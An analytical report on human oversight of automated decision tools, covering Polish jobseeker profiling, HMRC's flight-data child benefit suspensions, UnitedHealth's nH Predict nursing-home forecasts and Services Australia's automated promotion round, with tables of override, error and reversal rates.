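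Counsellors could also influence a profile without formally changing it. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and its 22 possible answers included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. Such choices could matter as much as an override, but the count of changed profiles wouldn't include a creative answer.

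The recorded changes may not all have helped the unemployed person. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when someone's attitude seemed not to match their answers. A counsellor who suspected that a man was exaggerating his willingness to work could use the override against him.

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling system in the Constitutional Court, mainly arguing that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. As in Arkansas, the legal challenge was mostly about who had made the rules and how. The government decided to scrap the system, which ended in 2019.

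### Could the profiles simply have been right?

If the computer hardly ever made a mistake, counsellors who left 99.42% of profiles alone were doing their job well.

The figures limit how many mistakes counsellors could have corrected. Of every 100,000 people, roughly 33,000 were in the third profile, and counsellors changed 580 profiles of any kind. The table shows the highest share of mistaken third-profile placements that counsellors could have caught, on the generous assumption that every change moved someone out of the third profile who didn't belong there. The error rates are invented.

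| Third profiles that were wrong | People wrongly placed | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 660 | 88% |
| 5% | 1,650 | 35% |
| 10% | 3,300 | 18% |
| 25% | 8,250 | 7% |

Overrides could have caught at least half of the mistakes only if no more than about 3.5% of third profiles were wrong. The tool was probably less accurate than that, because it relied on four-minute interviews and had no answer option for homelessness.

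Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm used to profile jobseekers in Poland failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. They had also fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses.

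None of this gives an actual error rate, partly because the same study found that the designers had wrongly defined the main variable, "employment potential". Without a sound definition, an auditor can't say with confidence which profile a person should have had. The objection also has some force because counsellors could adjust their entries. If they often did so to get a sensible result, the final profiles would have needed fewer overrides. But then some of the accuracy would have come from the counsellors, and a low override rate would be a poor argument for trusting the software.

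### Telling a missing power from an unused one

Polish counsellors changed about six profiles in every 1,000. If Arkansas nurses could change no hours at all, a table of outcomes would barely show the difference between the two systems. The written rules and the software's records are more informative. Poland's records show that counsellors could change profiles and that about half of them had tried it. Idaho staff had once reconsidered budgets and raised most of those they looked at, so abolishing that step removed a check that had been changing results.

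A low override rate can have causes other than deference to computers. In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers seldom changed their own decisions to match a risk score. The caseworkers explained the differences by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context, though they did not oppose such tools on principle. Polish counsellors, by contrast, mostly left the computer's profile in place. The jobs are too different for a firm comparison, but one explanation that fits both is that people tend to leave a decision alone once a person or a computer has made it.

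Arkansas could have let nurses add hours when the formula produced too few. Polish counsellors already had formal authority to change a jobseeker's profile, but they needed longer interviews and an easier way to record a change. Jobseekers also needed a right of appeal in case a counsellor didn't use that authority.

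## The UK's suspension of child benefit on travel data

Between August and October 2025, the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 people because flight records suggested that they had moved abroad. It later confirmed that more than 14,000 of them were eligible. In a trial a year earlier, HMRC staff had also looked for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, but HMRC dropped that check before the rollout. Idaho had similarly abolished reconsideration, but the UK published counts from before and after its change.

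About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, which is worth £27.05 a week for a first child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. After the first claim, a parent may not hear from HMRC again until the child turns 16, so someone who emigrates without reporting it can keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC originally estimated that such cases cost £10 million to £30 million a year. This section draws mostly on *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

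### How a holiday could look like emigration

For the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and flagged to HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

The records consisted mainly of information that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who had missed a flight or cancelled a trip. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The UK doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems didn't hold its records of arrivals.

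A missing return flight caused the same problem. Suppose a family flies from Belfast to Spain, flies back to Dublin and drives home across the land border. The UK flight records show a departure but no return, so after 12 weeks at home the family appears to have spent 12 weeks abroad. Coming back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel had the same effect, because the Home Office used only flight data. It had warned HMRC that travel data couldn't establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

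### What staff checked before a payment stopped

In the pilot, HMRC first removed matches for claimants who had died, no longer received the benefit or were already under enquiry. Experienced compliance staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employers' payroll records, for evidence that the remaining claimants had a UK job that continued during or after the supposed absence. This took judgement because a company director, for example, may be on a UK payroll without living in the UK. This check removed 12% of the original matches, and those claimants kept their payments. The check couldn't help parents who were self-employed or had no job.

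HMRC suspended the payments of the remaining 3,656 claimants as soon as it opened an enquiry. A member of staff had already looked for evidence that the match was wrong, but HMRC asked the claimants for evidence only after suspending their payments.

In the first rollout, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. Before suspending a payment, it screened out only deaths, closed claims, existing enquiries and government employees posted abroad. Nobody examined whether the claimant was likely to be living in the UK.

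HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not automated the suspensions, because staff made each decision manually and considered circumstances such as a request for more time. But claimants learned of the enquiry from the letter that announced the suspension, so they couldn't have asked for more time before the money stopped. The staff who suspended payments had little evidence except the match. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, also assured Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC took no automated decisions to end entitlement, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). That describes the final decision, for which staff did read the claimant's evidence, but the claimant had already gone without payments by then.

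As in Michigan, claimants had to disprove the suspicion themselves. They had a month to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from their child's school and a summary from their doctor. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, to identify people who remained eligible under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The letter used in the pilot had been five pages long. HMRC had never tested the longer letter, which it believes most claimants received. If a claimant didn't reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

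### Why HMRC dropped the payroll check

HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the check, and HMRC said they had felt empowered to decide this themselves.

HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change. The staff running it hadn't consulted HMRC's customer service specialists about the letters, and didn't realise until the rollout had begun that the Home Office was now searching for absences over the past five years instead of 12 months.

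A cross-government board that oversees data sharing had recommended the wider rollout based on the pilot's results. HMRC didn't tell the board about its planned changes before the final approval in July 2025, though they included removing the payroll check, the scheme's main safeguard. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter outside the board's remit, and its agreements did not require it to report changes made after the pilot. The board told the National Audit Office that it would still expect to hear about major changes.

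HMRC realised around the middle of October that something was wrong, as calls from claimants increased. Even so, it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning October 20, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month and introduced a simplified payroll check for the remaining cases. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents.

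### Why the published counts disagree

In January 2026, HMRC reported that it had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants by the end of December, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Two months later, it said that 13,700 claimants were eligible and 9,600 were not. The figures differ because the first count was wrong, not because HMRC reversed thousands of decisions to restore payments.

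HMRC's figures, before they were corrected, included cases that went through an early risk assessment but never became enquiries, as Beyond the Vote's summary explains (*Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026). Marks (2026) gave the committee a restated monthly series in September. The November figures below come from *Child Benefit*, a parliamentary answer by Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025).

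| Date | Source | Eligible | Ineligible | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, as first published | Tomlinson | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| December 2025, as first published | Civil Service World | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| December 2025, corrected | Marks | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026, corrected | Marks | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026 | National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
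| July 2026 | Marks | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The correction removed about 4,200 people from the eligible count for December and added about 4,400 to the open enquiries. The explanation seems incomplete because HMRC also raised its count of claimants in Northern Ireland from 346 to about 800. Leaving out cases it had never opened can't explain that increase.

The number of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 to 9,600 between December and February because HMRC closed its open cases. It had said in January that the people in them hadn't answered its letters or calls, and that it deemed them to have left the country. This is a reasonable guess, since someone who has emigrated may never see a letter sent to their old address, and an eligible parent who loses the benefit has a strong reason to complain. But some parents may have given up on the questionnaire. The published figures don't separate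 people who failed to reply from those whose evidence showed they had moved, so not all of the 9,300 are confirmed emigrants. HMRC has already reversed some of these decisions after claimants sent more evidence.

*HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the National Audit Office's press release for its audit, refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments without warning. This count seems to leave out the 5,327 people who also lost payments but had them restored by HMRC after the late payroll check. Including them, the full figure in April was 14,156.

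### How many suspensions were wrong

The National Audit Office's counts for both stages start from the matches that remained after the other early checks. Here, a wrong suspension is one where HMRC later accepted the claimant as eligible.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
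| Wrong suspensions | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| Wrong share of suspensions | 39% | 59% |
| Wrong suspensions as a share of matches | 34% | 59% |

In the pilot, 1,938 of the matches concerned eligible people, and the payroll check stopped 527 of them (about 27%) from losing payments. That share is modest, but staff achieved it with records that HMRC already held, and the claimants didn't have to do anything. In the first rollout, none of the eligible people among the matches in the table were identified before their payments were suspended.

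The missing payroll check can't explain the whole difference in error rates between the pilot and the rollout. If HMRC had also skipped the check in the pilot, it would have suspended another 527 eligible people, and 46% of the suspensions would have been wrong, compared with 59% in the rollout. So either the matches had become worse or HMRC had become more willing to accept people as eligible.

HMRC favours the second explanation, because it had started to accept confirmation by phone. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, in which case some of the 14,156 may not have been eligible. The pilot's stricter demands may have caused some eligible people to lose their benefit. But the matches probably became less reliable too. A long absence four years ago is weaker evidence about where someone lives now than a recent one, and the five-year search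 also picked up parents whose child was born after the absence.

The problem with the Irish border attracted attention, but Northern Ireland claimants made up only about 5% of the wrong suspensions. HMRC confirmed that 744 of the 826 claimants there (90%) were eligible.

The early payroll check might have prevented roughly 5,300 (38%) of the wrong suspensions, judging by the number the late check cleared. The true number could be lower, because the late check was more lenient than the pilot's. It could also be higher, because HMRC confirmed about 2,500 people as eligible in October, mostly before the late check began, and payroll records might have cleared some of them from the start. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament in January that HMRC couldn't fully separate the people cleared by payroll records from those who sent evidence.

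### Savings and harm

HMRC had good reason to think the travel data were useful. In the pilot, it judged 61% of the claimants it investigated to be ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that the scheme as a whole would save about £14 for every pound spent. The government usually expects at least £3 from such work. HMRC put the savings from the first rollout at £60 million.

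Both savings estimates come to more than £6,000 per ineligible claimant. The benefit for one child is about £1,400 a year, so HMRC probably counted several years of payments. If HMRC ended payments to eligible people who didn't reply, the savings would also include money it owed them.

Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden", which it considered better than making every claimant reconfirm their eligibility periodically. That is a fair argument for writing to 24,000 people instead of millions, but it doesn't justify stopping their payments before they have had a chance to answer.

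Claimants told journalists about the sudden loss of income, demands for repayment and the stress of collecting so many documents. HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout by February 2026. It finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but it couldn't tell auditors the average wait for payments to resume.

By April HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It pointed to this low figure and to the small number of complaints. Neither is a good measure of harm, because people had to apply for compensation and show financial loss or distress.

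The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had suspended payments for more eligible people than it needed to, but encouraged it to keep using data in new ways to find fraud. It recommended that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it cannot get the staff it planned for, and that it monitor claimants' experience as well as the number of ineligible claims it finds.

### The second rollout

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. Staff again check payroll records before opening an enquiry, and the Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its data. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and parents whose child was born after the absence. If claimants don't reply within a month, HMRC suspends their payments and gives them another month before it makes a final decision.

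It began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. By July 27, it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Marks presents this as evidence that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims.

The restored payroll check alone could account for the higher rate. If the 5,327 people cleared by the late check are left out of the first rollout, 49% of the remaining claimants were ineligible. It is also too early to judge, because the first cases to close tend to be those of people who reply. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

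The share of ineligible claimants also no longer shows how many suspensions were wrong, because eligible people who reply within the month keep their payments. Measuring that would require the number of people whose payments HMRC suspended and whom it later found to be eligible, which Marks's update doesn't include.

HMRC now expects to save less than its forecast of £350 million over five years. To make up some of the difference, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to return to searching for absences over a longer period. This time it proposes to exclude absences that ended before the parent's claim began, and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same reason.

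## Nursing-home coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, mainly for older Americans. The government pays the insurers a fixed amount per member to provide at least the same coverage as traditional Medicare, so an insurer keeps more money when its members use less care.

UnitedHealth Group, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, used an algorithm called nH Predict to forecast how long patients would need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Physicians still signed the coverage denials. UnitedHealth's reviewers had patients' medical records, whereas the HMRC staff who suspended child benefit had little evidence except a flight record. The dispute is about whether the reviewers' employer left them free to act on what they read.

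### The forecast and the people around it

nH Predict is made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020. A naviHealth employee called a care coordinator runs the algorithm for each patient. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the algorithm assesses the patient's mobility and cognition, and predicts their medical needs, length of stay and discharge date. Coordinators can authorise care, but the insurers say only a physician can issue a final denial on medical grounds.

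Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, describe a patient named Walter, whose insurer had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. naviHealth's algorithm forecast a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the insurer denied payment, a naviHealth medical director, who was a physician, asserted that Walter had recovered enough to leave and cited the forecast as one of the reasons. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes what appears to be the same case. It quotes a forecast based on "similar patients", and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

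Such a forecast can be right on average but wrong for many individuals. Past stays may also have ended for reasons other than recovery. For example, Medicare patients begin to share the cost after 20 days, so some may leave because they can't afford to stay. An algorithm trained on their stays would underestimate how much care similar patients need.

### A target for staying close to the forecast

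In November 2023, STAT reported that naviHealth had told case managers to keep patients' stays close to the length the algorithm forecast. Stays had to be within 3% of the forecast in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, according to Ars Technica's account of documents STAT obtained. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager, Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

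One percent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. But STAT's *Denied by AI* describes an "overall target", so a long stay might have been acceptable if a short one balanced it. Even an overall target of 1% would be very strict. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a forecast of 17 days. The forecasts are right on average, but the days patients need vary around them with a standard deviation of five, so about two-thirds need between 12 and 22. If she gives every patient exactly the right number of days, her average will still fall within 3% of the forecast only about half the time, and within 1% about one time in five. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the two targets. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, the target made no allowance for differences in patients' health.

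A target like this changes a reviewer's decisions without taking away her authority. She can recommend ending coverage on the forecast day without explanation, but if she recommends five more days, she has to argue for them and accept a worse performance record. She will sensibly argue only the clearest cases and follow the forecast in doubtful ones, even if she thinks it is poor. Polish counsellors faced a milder form of the same pressure, because they had to type a justification only when they changed a jobseeker's profile.

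The physician who signs the denial could correct this, but would have to disagree with both the forecast and the coordinator's recommendation. These may look like two independent opinions, even though the coordinator had a strong reason to follow the forecast. When employees did argue for more time, naviHealth's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

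STAT's evidence for the targets comes from internal documents and employees' accounts. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages from three insurers, but it cites STAT for the targets rather than the documents it obtained. The subcommittee considers it unlikely that informal pressure on employees would appear in official communications.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesman, Aaron Albright, told KFF Health News that the algorithm helps with discharge planning and that its predictions are "estimates only". The denial could be true even if the targets existed, since employees could make the decisions while managers penalised them for departing from the predictions.

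Reviewers can also lack the time to disagree. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, another private insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with a system that let them sign denials in batches. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the system sped up payment and did not deny anyone care, because it checked claims for treatment patients had already received. But nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's signature on such a denial does not show that the doctor reviewed the claim.

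### What the lawsuit has established

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, in a case now called *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. They alleged that the companies illegally used the algorithm to deny rehabilitation care while knowing it had a high error rate, according to STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials in Medicare Advantage* (2023).

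On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed the breach-of-contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether they did. The plaintiffs could win on these claims without proving that nH Predict's forecasts were inaccurate, and a physician's signature may not be enough for UnitedHealth if the physician did not really make the decision.

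In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that could answer this question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors from November 2017 onwards, and documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. That exclusion is sensible because the code would show how the algorithm calculates the length of a stay, but not what happened to employees who disagreed with it.

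UnitedHealth called the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", and the magistrate judge left that dispute for later. She repeated the Senate subcommittee's finding that denials had more than doubled, but only to explain why older documents were relevant, so the order doesn't establish that the algorithm caused the increase.

The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence to support their bid to sue on behalf of all affected members. In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, based on a doctrine that generally stops courts from altering prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion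 for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to figures the Senate subcommittee collected. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the figures that insurers had to report would not have shown the increase in post-acute denials.

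| Share of admission requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

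UnitedHealthcare thus refused about 3,000 requests for skilled nursing in 2019 and about 34,000 in 2022. The subcommittee connects this increase with naviHealth, which took over managing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members in 2021. The timing fits only partly, because the rate had already almost tripled by 2020. The dates are also disputed. UnitedHealth told the Minnesota court that it began using nH Predict on July 1, 2019. The earlier date may be because naviHealth was managing the length of some stays before it took over admissions.

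Other rows of the table weaken the case against the algorithm. UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose steeply for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. According to the company's declaration in *Lokken*, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those settings, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Humana had a contract with naviHealth from 2017, but its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. Something other than nH Predict, such as a stricter reading of the coverage rules, must have contributed to UnitedHealthcare's increase.

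The table also covers refused admissions, while the reported targets applied to patients already in a facility. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. Notes in a January 2022 presentation suggest otherwise, since they describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare replied that the notes were wrong if they meant the algorithm made the decision.

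The clearest documented link between automation and denials comes from a different tool, a model UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021 that approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff. Reviews became faster and denials increased, although clinicians still made them. According to the minutes of an internal committee, denials increased because reviewers found evidence against the requests that earlier reviewers had missed. That would mean the tool made reviews more accurate. But it may instead have made reviewers too suspicious by leading them to expect that a request set aside for them was a bad one. The committee tentatively approved the model, but determining which explanation is correct would require an independent check of the denied requests.

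### Why almost every appeal succeeded

In June 2026, the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers June 2024 requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers and their contractors denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

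naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17% to 99%, because nobody re-examined the 82% that were not appealed. The *Lokken* complaint mistakenly treats a reversal rate of about 90% as the algorithm's error rate.

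Even so, it is a bad sign for the original reviews that insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. Some appeals may have supplied missing documents, but that would mean the first reviewer had refused care without asking for them. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports lower reversal rates of 36% for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The inspector general questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

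UnitedHealthcare had noticed the problem by December 2022, when a group of its employees discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. They said they wanted to make "the correct decision early in the process". The subcommittee suspected that they wanted to correct only the decisions that patients would challenge. Doing so would lower an insurer's reversal rate, but people who were unlikely to appeal would still be just as likely to be wrongly denied coverage.

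HHS OIG's figures leave out patients whose coverage ended during a stay, the group a length-of-stay target would harm most. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS requesting figures on these patients by July 28, 2026. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they also asked how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice ending their coverage. Such patients have to win every new appeal to stay covered.

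### What federal rules require of the clinician

Before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, federal regulations require a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise to review the decision. Under rules that took effect in 2024, the insurer may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting, even when a cheaper alternative exists.

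In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said insurers may use algorithms to "assist" in predicting a length of stay but must base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. A medical director would therefore break the rules by ending coverage on day 17 only because an algorithm had predicted a 17-day stay. The decision would be harder to fault if the director wrote that the patient could now walk 50 feet, even if the prediction had prompted it.

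The Senate subcommittee criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a forecast from influencing the clinician. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and that their internal committees adopt rules to protect reviewers' judgement. CMS had earlier declined to make insurers report the software and people involved in each decision, because it thought the extra work outweighed the benefit. Without those records, an auditor would struggle to tell whether a reviewer had considered a denial or just signed it.

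CMS is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, where treatment rarely requires prior approval, according to KFF. The pilot, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), began in six states in January 2026. It covers a limited set of services, including skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, but not nursing-home stays. Private technology companies screen the requests for approval. When CMS announced the pilot in 2025, it promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request.

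CMS also said the companies would receive a share of the savings from care they prevent. This gives them a financial reason to discourage clinicians from approving requests that the software marks for refusal, even if they set no formal target.

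## Official reviews of automated shortlisting in Australia and the UK

Benefit agencies and insurers usually send reviewers the cases that a system has marked as doubtful. In hiring, software scores a large number of applicants and managers tend to concentrate on those with high scores, so nobody may ever read the answers of a good applicant with a low score.

In Australia, independent committees re-examined some of the promotions from one automated selection round and overturned 11. The UK's data protection regulator talked to more than 30 employers and concluded that many were probably letting software decide without realising it.

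### A promotion round without a selection panel

Services Australia, whose predecessor ran Robodebt, employs more than 34,000 people and often fills many similar jobs at once. In December 2020 it advertised roles at grades 5 and 6 of the Australian Public Service and received about 18,000 applications. Having a selection panel sift that many applications and interview candidates is slow and takes a lot of staff time. According to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022), Services Australia instead outsourced the selection to a recruitment specialist, which ran it entirely online with AI-assisted and automated techniques.

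Applicants took a series of assessments, including psychometric tests (standardised tests of abilities or personality), questionnaires and self-recorded video answers. They had to reach the pass mark on each assessment to go on to the next. Their rating on the last one determined whether they entered a pool of suitable candidates for grade 5, grade 6 or both. From August 2021, Services Australia filled vacancies from these pools and promoted 747 public servants.

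No panel sifted or interviewed the applicants. The commissioner's report doesn't specify whether a person or a program rated the last assessment, or what the officials who approved the promotions looked at. Someone may well have watched the final videos, but would have seen only the applicants who had passed every earlier stage.

A series of tests with pass marks can exclude many good candidates even if each test is fairly accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 strong candidates face three tests, each of which wrongly fails 10% of the strong candidates who take it. The first test leaves 900, the second 810 and the third 729. An interviewer at the end could reject weak candidates who had passed the tests, but would never meet the 271 strong candidates who had failed one.

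### What the review committees found

Australian public servants can ask the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official, to review a promotion that they applied for and a colleague won. A committee of three compares the promoted employee with the applicants who asked for the review. It reads the recruitment records, the referees' reports and any statements submitted, and it can hold its own interviews. If it decides that one of those applicants has more merit for the job, it makes a new promotion decision, which the agency must accept.

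The commissioner received 279 applications about the Services Australia round. Sixteen committees reviewed 115 of the 747 promotions, upheld 104 and overturned 11.

An overturned promotion means only that the committee judged another applicant to have more merit. The committees don't examine the selection process, so they could not have found that a test was invalid or that the software had made a mistake. They may also have had evidence the tests didn't collect, because applicants can add new information in their statements.

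Even so, the committees overturned an unusually large share of the promotions they reviewed from this round, 11 of 115, or 9.6%. In all their other reviews that year they overturned 1 of 154, or 0.65%, almost exactly the overall rate of the year before. The size of the round may explain part of the difference, since a committee that compares a promoted employee with dozens of rivals is more likely to find a better candidate than one that compares two people. But the commissioner, Linda Waugh, concluded that the process had not always selected the best candidates. After several meetings with her office, Services Australia reviewed its recruitment and changed its plans for future rounds.

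Like other reversal rates, the 9.6% covers only decisions that somebody challenged, so it isn't an error rate for all 747 promotions.

Most people who might have been wrongly rejected probably had no way to find out. Only permanent public servants at grade 5 or below could ask for a review, and only if they had applied for the same location as the person promoted. They had to ask within 14 days of the official notice of the promotion.

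The 279 applications also overstate how many disappointed people came forward. In a large round, employees who were promoted often apply for a review of their colleagues' promotions as a precaution, in case a committee overturns their own. Across all agencies that year, 84% of eligible applications came from these promoted employees and only 116 from unsuccessful candidates. Even if all 116 had concerned the Services Australia round, they would be less than 1% of its 18,000 applications. The reviews are therefore reasonable evidence that some of the wrong people were promoted, but they provide very little information about candidates who failed an early test.

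Unlike the tribunal rulings against Robodebt, the reviews led to a change in the system. One office saw all the overturned promotions, noticed that they came from the same round and raised this with Services Australia. The office had only two employees to handle all applications for promotion reviews, and the surge from Services Australia created a backlog. The agency then paid for two more positions for six months, which helped but was a little awkward because it was the agency under review.

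### What the commissioner asked of agencies

Waugh's office published advice for agencies in November 2022. Macdonald (2022), in *Merit protection commissioner releases new guidance on AI recruitment*, linked the advice to the overturned promotions. In a survey for the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment*, 15 of 66 agencies had used such tools in the previous year. Most agencies that had stopped using AI tools said they did so mainly because the tools didn't work as intended.

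The guidance makes agencies responsible for selecting on merit even when a contractor runs the process. It advises them to check that a tool measures qualities the job requires, and to look for independent research, because vendors sponsor much of the research that is easily available. It says agencies should also ask whether the vendor has tested the tool on disabled people and First Nations people, and teach staff about automation bias.

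Some of the advice directly addresses the weaknesses of the Services Australia round. Agencies should minimise "hard screening decisions", where a single AI-assisted assessment rules a candidate out. They should combine several tools, including traditional ones, into an overall ranking. The guidance also says it is beneficial for people to actively review the AI's choices at different stages, but it doesn't specify how many rejected candidates they should check.

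Its most useful suggestion may be to run a new tool alongside the old method. If a panel assessed a random sample of all applicants without seeing their scores, the agency could count the applicants in it whom the tool rejected but the panel would have chosen. The review committees could not produce that figure. The panel might also be wrong, but the agency would at least know where the two methods disagreed.

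Services Australia has since described a process with more human involvement. Documents from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) cover two of its tools. One is an online skills assessment that may use machine learning. Staff first agree on what good, medium and poor answers look like, then check a random sample of responses after the software has scored every candidate. The other tool records video interviews, and members of a Services Australia panel assess the answers themselves. According to the documents, Services Australia also said that no single tool would be the sole method of assessment.

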